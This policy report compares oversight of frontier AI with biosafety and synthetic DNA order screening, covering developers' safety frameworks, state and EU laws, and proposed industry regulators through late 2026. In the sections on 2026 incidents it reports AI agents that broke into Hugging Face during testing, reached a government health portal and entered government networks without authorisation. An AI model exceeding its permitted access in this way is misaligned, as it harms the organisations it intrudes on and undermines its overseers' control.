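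Under the proposal, the federal standards institute NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would write a common scale within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and require safeguards for each level. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents. A team of federal examiners would then work inside each leading company, with full access to its facilities and models, and check the safeguards while the company was still building a model.

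The proposal's scale is based on the CDC's biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities. Its use of resident federal examiners is based on the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. Even a level 4 laboratory normally has periodic inspections rather than a resident federal examiner, so the proposal is stricter than biosafety oversight on this point.

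Six months is not absurdly short for a first version, since NIH issued its Guidelines sixteen months after Asilomar. But NIH could build on decades of work with dangerous microbes, and it kept revising the rules for years. The nuclear categories are even easier to apply, because they depend largely on how much radioactive material a building contains, which an inspector can measure. Nobody has a comparable measure of a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

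### When the hazard appears after training

Biologists usually know what a sample contains, so they can choose the biosafety level before opening it. AI developers find out what a model can do by testing it after training, when the weights are already on the company's computers under whatever security it chose in advance. A threshold that triggers protection only after testing can therefore come too late to prevent theft during training.

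Laboratories have a rule for uncertain hazards. The US manual puts a new microbe that closely resembles a level 4 agent at level 4 until there is enough evidence to move it down. NIH took the same approach to gene splicing in 1976. AI developers have more often kept existing safeguards until tests suggest that a model needs more. Anthropic came closer to the laboratory rule with Claude Opus 4, when it strengthened safeguards before the tests were conclusive. For such cases, Asilomar is a better precedent than the finished table of levels, because the scientists there also had to set precautions for things that did not yet exist.

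Test results are also less stable for models than for pathogens. A strain of tuberculosis is about as dangerous in Boston as in Nairobi, but a model that fails a task in a company's test may succeed later, when a user gives it better instructions or connects it to other software. A developer would have to repeat its assessment after such changes, much as a laboratory does when it adopts a new method. This practice of reassessment carries over well from biosafety, and so does the WHO's warning against relying on one number. A model can be good at finding software flaws and poor at biology, so it may need strong controls on requests about software flaws and few on requests about biology.

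Laboratory containment practices apply only partly to frontier AI. Protecting model weights from theft is similar to keeping a virus inside a laboratory, because in both cases a stolen copy can multiply until it is impossible to recover. But a developer, unlike a laboratory, sells the public access to what it is protecting. It therefore also needs safeguards that work while millions of strangers use the model, and biosafety offers little guidance on those.

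The top of the scale is harder to apply to AI. Level 4 laboratories are expensive, but engineers know how to build them. Mills reports that researchers have not found technical solutions for controlling the most advanced models, and that some people at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new ones. Regulators could define a highest hazard level for AI without knowing what safeguards it should require. At Asilomar, scientists agreed not to do experiments they could not yet contain.

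## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

A biologist who needs a gene can upload its sequence to a company's website and receive the DNA by post. Most customers want it for medicines, crops or basic research, but someone could order parts of a dangerous virus. Many of the companies that sell DNA, known as providers, therefore screen both the orders and the customers. This industry resembles frontier AI more closely than the other six do. It is young, competitive and international, and the main danger comes from what a customer might do with the product. It has had a shared code since 2009 and an ISO standard since 2024, but in late 2026 US law still did not require every provider to screen.

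### What providers check

Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a close match, a human expert decides whether to accept the order, ask the customer for more information or refuse. The provider also confirms who the customer is and checks the name against official lists of banned buyers.

*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) reports that national and international guidance had converged on five practices by 2025. Providers verify every customer's identity and apply stricter checks to orders that contain a "sequence of concern", one that could contribute to serious harm. For those orders, they also establish that the customer is a legitimate researcher and has a legitimate use for the DNA. They also look at resellers and other intermediaries who might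 pass the DNA on.

A university laboratory might need only to confirm its identity to order the gene for a jellyfish's glowing protein, but it should expect questions about the project if it orders a toxin gene. A new company with no publications or university affiliation is harder to judge, and Carter and colleagues find that providers still lack clear guidance on how much checking is enough.

### Rival codes and one consortium

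Chemical and nuclear companies tightened their rules after people had died or a reactor had melted down, whereas DNA companies acted in anticipation of harm. In 2002 scientists in New York State built infectious poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, without starting from live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes two later events that worried the companies more directly. In 2004 Congress made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime punishable by at least 25 years in prison, and defined the virus so broadly that providers feared an ordinary order might make them accomplices. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a short piece of smallpox DNA, chosen to be as harmless as possible, delivered to a house in London.

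Seven companies formed a consortium that summer, partly to prevent misuse and partly to influence the regulation they expected. They agreed with the FBI on how to report suspicious orders, but the group depended on volunteers and became inactive. Five German firms then started a second association and drafted a code under which experts would examine each suspicious match. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automated check against a preselected list, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics objected that many firms already screened more thoroughly, and the two companies dropped the proposal by September.

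On 19 November 2009, the same two companies joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Their Harmonized Screening Protocol kept review by human experts. In the founding announcement, ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the companies promised to screen the complete sequence of every gene order. The protocol also covered customer checks, record keeping, the refusal and reporting of orders, and compliance with existing law. The companies had chosen the stricter approach without a legal duty to do so, although everyone involved knew that federal officials were preparing their own guidance.

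When the consortium formed, the biotechnology trade publication GEN reported that the five founders made 80 per cent of all synthesised genes. That figure covers only genes, which a few years earlier had been a small part of the synthetic DNA market, when most vendors sold much shorter strands. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) says the consortium represents a majority of the global synthesis market.

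### Voluntary government guidance

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a draft of its *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) eight days after the consortium formed, and a final version in October 2010. Officials chose voluntary guidance because it was easier to update than a law and required no new regulatory apparatus. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* presents the consortium's protocol as a way of carrying out this guidance. The first protocol came before the draft, but the consortium wrote later versions to match the government's text, so the protocol and the guidance influenced each other. Some companies thought the government's standard was lower than the one they already followed.

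The J. Craig Venter Institute found in 2015 that voluntary compliance was widespread, and noted that federal grantees and contractors bought much of the synthetic DNA sold in the United States. If these buyers could use only companies that screened orders, providers would have a strong reason to screen. The government's biosecurity advisers had recommended such a funding condition in December 2006.

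In January 2018, a Canadian team published a method for building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The White House began reviewing the screening guidance that year, but the review stalled until 2020. It led to HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), which was voluntary, like the guidance it replaced. The old guidance recommended that providers screen for stretches of 200 DNA letters from regulated pathogens and toxins. The new guidance reduced the length to 50 and added RNA and harmful sequences from unregulated organisms. It also covered resellers, users, and the makers of benchtop synthesisers, which produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

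### A condition of federal grants

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed the same month, tied screening to research funding. Under the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) from OSTP, the White House science office, researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy from compliant providers from 26 April 2025. Providers declared their own compliance, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* listed those that had done so. Two federal agencies were supposed to develop technical specifications and stress tests, but neither had produced them when President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025.

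Nine days after the buying rule was due to start, Trump signed an order on biological research that gave agencies 90 days to revise or replace the rule. That deadline passed on 3 August 2025 without new guidance, as the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* records. Researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they were unsure which rules still applied, and the uncertainty lasted another fifteen months.

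### The consortium protocol and ISO 20688-2

ISO 20688-2, published in March 2024, sets requirements for the production and quality control of double-stranded DNA, with biosecurity as one of several topics (ISO, 2024). Much of the standard is about whether customers receive the DNA they ordered.

The US standards institute, NIST, led the American delegation to ISO, and the standard's definition of a dangerous sequence resembles the one in the 2023 guidance, so ISO did not simply adopt the consortium's text. Most of the drafting must have come before Biden's order of 30 October 2023, because voting on the final draft, ISO (2023), opened on 8 December. Epstein and colleagues, however, date NIST's support to after the order.

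| | Consortium protocol | ISO 20688-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Member companies | National standards bodies, through ISO's biotechnology committee |
| Main subject | Preventing misuse | Quality of double-stranded DNA |
| Sequence check | Every gene order, against the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and a public database | Sequences of 50 base pairs or more that contribute to harm |
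| Customer check | Identity of every customer; genes from regulated pathogens only for legitimate laboratories | Identity, and whether the customer's details fit the order |
| Force | Members commit to follow it | Voluntary unless a law or contract cites it |

The protocol also instructs members to keep screening records for at least eight years. The ISO standard's wording is weaker than its status suggests. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026) notes that the standard says producers "should" screen, and ISO uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements.

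There is little sign that ISO status changed what companies do. Berman judges that providers have adopted both documents unevenly and that nobody enforces either. The consortium revised its protocol in September 2024, but with the stated aim of aligning with US guidance and the new funding framework. Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* also pointed to the federal framework when explaining the rules to customers. Providers had an obvious reason to care about that framework because it decided whether grant holders could buy from them. A small effect of the ISO standard can't be ruled out without a count of screening companies from before and after March 2024. The standard could matter more if governments cite it, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends that US rules align with it.

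### Providers outside the code

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known providers worldwide have a screening system that outsiders can identify. The count comes from IBBIS, a Geneva organisation that promotes screening. Other companies may screen without advertising it. The count also treats small and large firms equally, so consortium members could still sell most of the world's synthetic genes. Researchers whom IBBIS interviewed across 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the providers they used.

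Some companies skip screening to save money, which also lets them deliver faster and ask for less paperwork. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) warns that the market favours these companies. Screening software is a small part of the cost, since IBBIS and SecureDNA provide theirs for free. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, says the larger expense is skilled staff to review the orders that the software flags.

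This expense weighs more heavily as DNA gets cheaper. If screening costs an average of *c* per order, and a gene of *L* letters sells for *p* per letter, screening costs this fraction of the price:

*c* / (*pL*)

Suppose screening an order for a 1,000-letter gene costs $5. That is 0.5 per cent of the price at $1 a letter, but 10 per cent at 5 cents a letter. A provider that does not screen can keep the savings or undercut its rivals, while an attack using its DNA would damage the whole industry.

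### Tests of actual practice

In 2024, MIT researchers sent 38 providers orders designed to get past screening. A skilled laboratory could have used the DNA to rebuild the 1918 influenza virus. Thirty-six providers shipped it. Consortium membership made almost no difference, since 12 of the 13 members and 24 of the 25 non-members shipped the DNA.

The consortium called the study misleading. It said the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. But Zakaria and colleagues describe the customer as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. If the consortium is right, the companies trusted a well-known university, which is roughly how customer screening is meant to work. If it is wrong, the customer checks failed badly. The test used deliberately difficult orders, so it does not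 show how often providers would catch simpler ones.

Separate interviews with 18 companies, also from 2024, found large differences in how sensitive their screening was and how they monitored it. The interviewers blamed a lack of standardised oversight. In 2025 a team that included Microsoft and two DNA companies showed that AI-designed proteins could escape some screening tools. The team then helped develop a software update that flagged 97 per cent of the dangerous sequences in a second trial.

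Regular audits require agreement on what a provider should catch. A consortium working group built a prototype set of test sequences. Its paper, *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, attributes the difficulty to the breadth of biological risks and ambiguous definitions of risk. The group's successor had not issued a test set by June 2026. Payment card assessors have a clearer target because they can search for forbidden data.

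### The November 2026 policy

The White House issued its replacement framework on 5 November 2026. It takes effect in stages and applies in full from October 2027, according to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 letters or more with a system that NIST has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep their records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers must block any job that a verified system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

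The main advance since 2024 is that NIST will test suppliers and screening systems itself instead of accepting the suppliers' word. Penalties also apply to buyers, whose institutions can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years, even if only one researcher was responsible for the violation. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, not those already in laboratories.

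The policy still does not cover privately funded laboratories. A supplier with both kinds of customer may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to start. A future president could also change the policy, as happened to the 2024 framework.

### Laws that would cover every provider

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, introduced in the Senate in January 2026, would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesisers in the United States to screen. NTI reports that both chambers have bipartisan bills and wants Congress to combine them early in 2027. Neither had passed by mid-November, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless their sponsors reintroduce them. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, security experts and former White House officials have called for mandatory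 screening.

Major US synthesis companies support a law that would require all providers to screen orders. They already pay for screening, so the law would remove the cost advantage of rivals that don't. Hopkins lists regulatory capture as a risk, meaning established companies could shape the rules to suit themselves. Free screening software makes it harder to shut out small competitors this way, unless the rules require a lot of expert review.

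California has taken a smaller step through purchasing. A 2022 law requires its state university system to write purchasing guidance for synthetic genes and to consider the consortium's criteria. Maryland considered a bill on certifying providers in 2021, but the sponsors withdrew it after an industry group objected to a patchwork of state rules.

Britain published screening guidance in October 2024 but left compliance voluntary. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, from December 2025, would require companies to screen orders, report suspicious transactions and build screening into benchtop machines. The Act was still under consideration in June 2026, and New Zealand had a similar proposal in its Gene Technology Bill. Hopkins expects that US market-access rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, since foreign providers would have to screen to keep their American customers.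 The rules would not give them a reason to screen orders from elsewhere, so the effect would depend largely on whether they used one system for all customers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa want more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026).

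## Frontier AI developers' safety frameworks since 2023

Since 2023, the leading developers of frontier AI have published safety frameworks, made several rounds of promises to governments and begun to plan their own regulator. The European Union and some US states have given parts of the frameworks legal force. In early December 2026, the US federal government still relied mainly on promises, although AI agents had broken into several organisations' computers that year and the heads of three leading developers were asking for regulation.

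### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

The first commitments were a response to predicted harms rather than an accident. ChatGPT had made AI's progress obvious to the public, and researchers were warning that later models might help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House, and nine more signed over the following year. They promised to test models before release and protect them from theft. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* also lists promises to let outsiders report security flaws and to publish each system's capabilities and limitations. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered much the same issues.

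Days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, the closest thing the industry has to a trade association. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes technical guidance and helps members share information about threats, but it does not inspect member companies.

Anthropic published the first individual framework in September 2023, with safety levels loosely based on those for laboratories, and OpenAI followed in December. OpenAI rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity and help with biological or similar weapons. After safeguards were applied, it would release a model only if every rating was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if every rating was high or lower. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 used tests meant to show when a model was approaching a dangerous level of ability.

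That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish such a framework by February 2025. Four more joined later. The companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below them. This was stricter than anything in the White House commitments, but each company chose its own thresholds and decided for itself whether a model had crossed them.

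### Looser and stricter revisions

Companies can revise the frameworks they write, as OpenAI did in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and dealt with it through its ordinary rules for users. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it announced the change and judged that overall risk would not rise much. Under this clause, one careless developer could lower the standard that a careful one has to meet, which builds the free-rider problem into the framework. The revision was stricter in other ways, and added research on models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards.

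In May 2025, shortly before first applying its security standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with unusual access to its systems. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic argued that pausing would do little good if less careful competitors carried on. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports, some with outside review. Readers can learn more from these reports than from the old policy, but Anthropic is no longer bound by the promise to pause, which was its most demanding commitment.

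Google DeepMind mostly made its framework stricter. In September 2025 it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and extended its safety reviews to some models that only its own staff would use.

The trade association owned the Responsible Care code, so chemical companies could not rewrite it when it became inconvenient, though they could ignore it. AI developers more often change the text of their safety frameworks, and those changes are at least visible.

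### How far companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments on a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, giving credit only for publicly disclosed conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 52 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and eleven scored zero.

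A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, and some signatories, such as Adobe, are not frontier developers. The study is better evidence that outsiders could not tell whether the companies had kept their word. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to disclose how they comply, in a form that others can verify.

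Developers faced few consequences for breaking their safety commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation for the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and no authority had the power to decide who was right.

### Routes into law

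Since 2025 governments have tried several of the routes that older industries' codes took.

| Step | Route | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Endorsement by a regulator | Signatories can use it to show that they comply with binding law |
| California's SB 53 | Statute | In force, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Statute | Takes effect in January 2027 |
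| Texas's AI law | Safe harbour | In force, but aimed mainly at other harms |
| UK plan for best practice | Possible first step towards a consensus standard | Voluntary |
| Australia's planned law | Statute | Announced, with a bill expected in early 2027 |

The EU has gone furthest in formalizing developers' safety frameworks. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but does not explain in detail how. Independent experts therefore drafted a Code of Practice, with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter adopts the basic design of the companies' frameworks. A developer must set risk levels in advance, test its model against them, and send a report to the Commission's AI Office before putting the model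 on the market. It must normally also bring in outside evaluators.

Signing the code is voluntary. A developer that follows it can use it as evidence of compliance, while one that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. The code is weaker than a full safe harbour because the Act reserves the presumption of compliance for European harmonised standards, which can eventually replace the code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

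California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers must publish a framework, follow it, and explain how it takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

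The law makes a company's own promises legally binding, so breaking a framework can now lead to a fine. Cautious lawyers may therefore advise companies to promise less. The law sets no minimum for a framework's contents and requires no outside audit, and a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version within 30 days and gives its reasons. The law's effect will depend largely on how officials use it, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

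New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Texas offers a defence to companies that substantially comply with NIST's risk management framework for AI or another recognised framework. The Texan law mainly prohibits systems built intentionally to encourage self-harm, crime or unlawful discrimination, so the defence gives developers little reason to guard against a model that behaves dangerously by accident.

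Britain has so far not imposed legal duties on frontier AI developers. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a government plan to work with developers on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards", and states that the institute does not want to mandate requirements. The institute has tested frontier models for three years, so it has more relevant experience than most standards committees, but it has no legal right to see a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this among ten gaps in British policy, along with the lack of independent verification and the lack of any power to stop a dangerous system.

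Australia announced on 10 November 2026 that it would make safety obligations mandatory. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, reports that the planned law would create a regulator and require independent evaluations and rapid incident reports. The government has not yet specified the penalties. According to Mills, the trigger was an OpenAI agent gaining unauthorised access in June to a government portal for health insurance statistics.

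### What the standards bodies have published

Consensus standards have contributed little on frontier risk. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard for AI, in December 2023. It requires an organisation to assign responsibility, assess risks, keep records and correct mistakes, and it applies the same requirements to a bank with a customer-service chatbot and a company training the world's most capable model. Anthropic obtained certification under the standard in January 2025. ISO/IEC 23894 gives general guidance on managing AI risks. Neither document specifies which dangerous abilities a developer should test for, or how secure its model weights should be. ISO 14001 and ISO 35001 have the same limitation for pollution and laboratory safety.

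The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have worked mainly on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, as the European Commission asked them to. Even those standards ran so late that in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that depended on them. Developers of frontier models therefore still look to the Code of Practice. SB 53 similarly requires companies to take account of international standards, but there are hardly any for frontier AI.

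### The break-ins of 2026

At the start of 2026, the Trump administration opposed anything resembling a drug regulator for AI. In June, an executive order set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to new models before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes ways to strengthen the order and objects to accepting AI's outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence."

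Officials were already going beyond the voluntary system. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that fears of cyberattacks led them to restrict or delay access to frontier models twice that summer, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A company that wanted to stay on good terms with the government could hardly refuse such a request, but no published rule defined what the government would accept.

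During a safety test, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-source models and code. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the break-in as the event that set off the new push for safety rules. It also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. A class action in California accuses OpenAI of breaking a state computer fraud law, and the plaintiffs argue that the company cannot excuse itself by saying the agents acted autonomously.

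The frameworks did not prevent these incidents, even though OpenAI's had been in place for more than two years. The early frameworks concentrated on deciding whether a finished model was safe to release, whereas the Hugging Face agents did their damage during testing. The AI Security Institute likewise finds that risks now appear earlier, while a company is still developing a model. Frameworks have sometimes changed companies' behaviour. For example, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether they were necessary. Nobody has shown whether the frameworks have reduced the number of serious incidents. Agents became more capable and gained access to more systems over the same period, so the number could have risen even if the frameworks helped.

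In September, pressure also came from inside the companies. Researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) also reports opposition from President Trump, who called the warnings "hoaxes", and from Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, who said that predictions of human extinction had no scientific basis.

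### Three models for a regulator

Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman each published a plan for regulating their own industry. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, but they disagreed about who should have the final say.

In July 2026, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a US standards body modelled on FINRA. The industry would provide most of the funding, the federal government would supervise, and the board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. The body would first choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were public. Its developer would share it with the body for up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories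 to test the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and to look for signs of deception.

Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train models to pass them. It would update the tests as often as every quarter, far more often than ISO or NERC revises its standards. If the danger became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

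Review would be voluntary at first. Once the method had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could sell it in the United States. Starting with voluntary review limits the damage a poor test can do, and the electricity industry also had years of practice with its rules before they became mandatory. But Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, and companies that disliked the results would have a reason to keep finding fault with the tests. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a much shorter review would satisfy the wording.

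Amodei wanted a federal agency similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block model releases from the agency's first day. This avoids the voluntary period, but it needs an act of Congress and enough government staff who understand the models. Altman based his plan on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A forum led by the United States would certify countries and companies, and those that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. Of the three plans, Altman's deals most directly with developers abroad. It would also require governments to agree on standards that their experts have not yet written.

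Hassabis's plan won praise from Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Critics worried about regulatory capture. The largest developers already have the lawyers and security staff to complete a complicated certification process, while a new company would have to hire them. Hassabis tried to meet this objection by exempting every model below the frontier. That helps a small company only until its models can compete with the leaders', which is when the leaders would gain most from a difficult test.

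### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Treasury backed a plan for a public-private regulator, and the White House drafted an executive order. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the effort stalled after Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

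Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun discussing a standards body before Amodei's September appeal, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on Hassabis's idea. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027.

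The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and certify auditors. It would also specify what companies must do to keep their earlier voluntary promises, which would address the vagueness that Wang and colleagues found. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, already does some testing, and some members doubted that it had the resources for more.

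Membership was just as unsettled. Meta and many open-source developers would probably escape the first round of assessments, though the authority could bring them in if their models became capable enough. The authority would write the benchmarks for deciding this, so the companies that founded it would have a large say in which of their competitors came under its rules.

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He wrote that the dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with all three founders, but the history of Nasdaq's dealers makes the complaint hard to dismiss. Another objection was that the authority might change very little. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create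 a new organisation mainly to respond to public worry.

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the founders based the authority on FINRA but that its enforcement powers remained unclear. FINRA is powerful mostly because brokerages can't legally operate outside it. Without federal supervision, AI developers could decline to join the new authority, so in that respect the plan is closer to the securities dealers' voluntary conference of the mid-1930s. The companies had not announced a launch by early December 2026.

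### The Joint Commitment of 29 September

Five days after The Information's report, Trump and the chief executives or other senior leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The signatories included both executives who had opposed a public-private regulator. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

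Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the four "layers" that each company promised to put in place:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
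4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The promise of outside assessment improves on 2023, when the companies agreed to let outsiders look for flaws but not to have their safety controls audited. But each company still designs its own controls and chooses its own auditor, who reports on whether those controls work as the company intended. A company with modest controls could therefore pass, as a chemical company with modest targets could pass a Responsible Care audit.

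Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Zuckerberg said it was only a start. In a Cato Institute commentary, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the agreement as a path towards a self-regulatory standard but finds that it leaves other questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the danger.

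AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), an aggregator's summary, reports that on 9 October the administration ordered all AI companies to report and fix security incidents. An Anthropic model had entered government networks without permission, and the company had disclosed it. A new interagency body called the Super Intelligence Force would oversee the rule. The administration did not specify penalties, so it is unclear how much more binding the order is than the agreement of ten days earlier.

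In early December the same body set the Joint Commitment's first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what the six companies agreed to do.

| What each company will do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Give some of its own staff the job of watching over model safety | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
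| Adopt minimum standards for these controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check compliance | January 2027 |

Outsiders will be able to check some of this, such as whether a company has hired an auditor. But the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will start work a month before the companies have to settle the minimum standards.

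Developers also continued to make more general promises. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed ten "Dumfries House Principles" in December, after King Charles III invited AI leaders to a meeting in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs policy conferences, drafted the text.

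### Bills in Congress

Three bills would replace the federal promises with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does case by case. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would leave testing to independent verification organisations.

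The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before any internal use, which might catch dangerous behaviour that a review before public release would miss. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. CAISI could also limit how quickly a company increased its models' abilities, and require human oversight of AI systems that do AI research.

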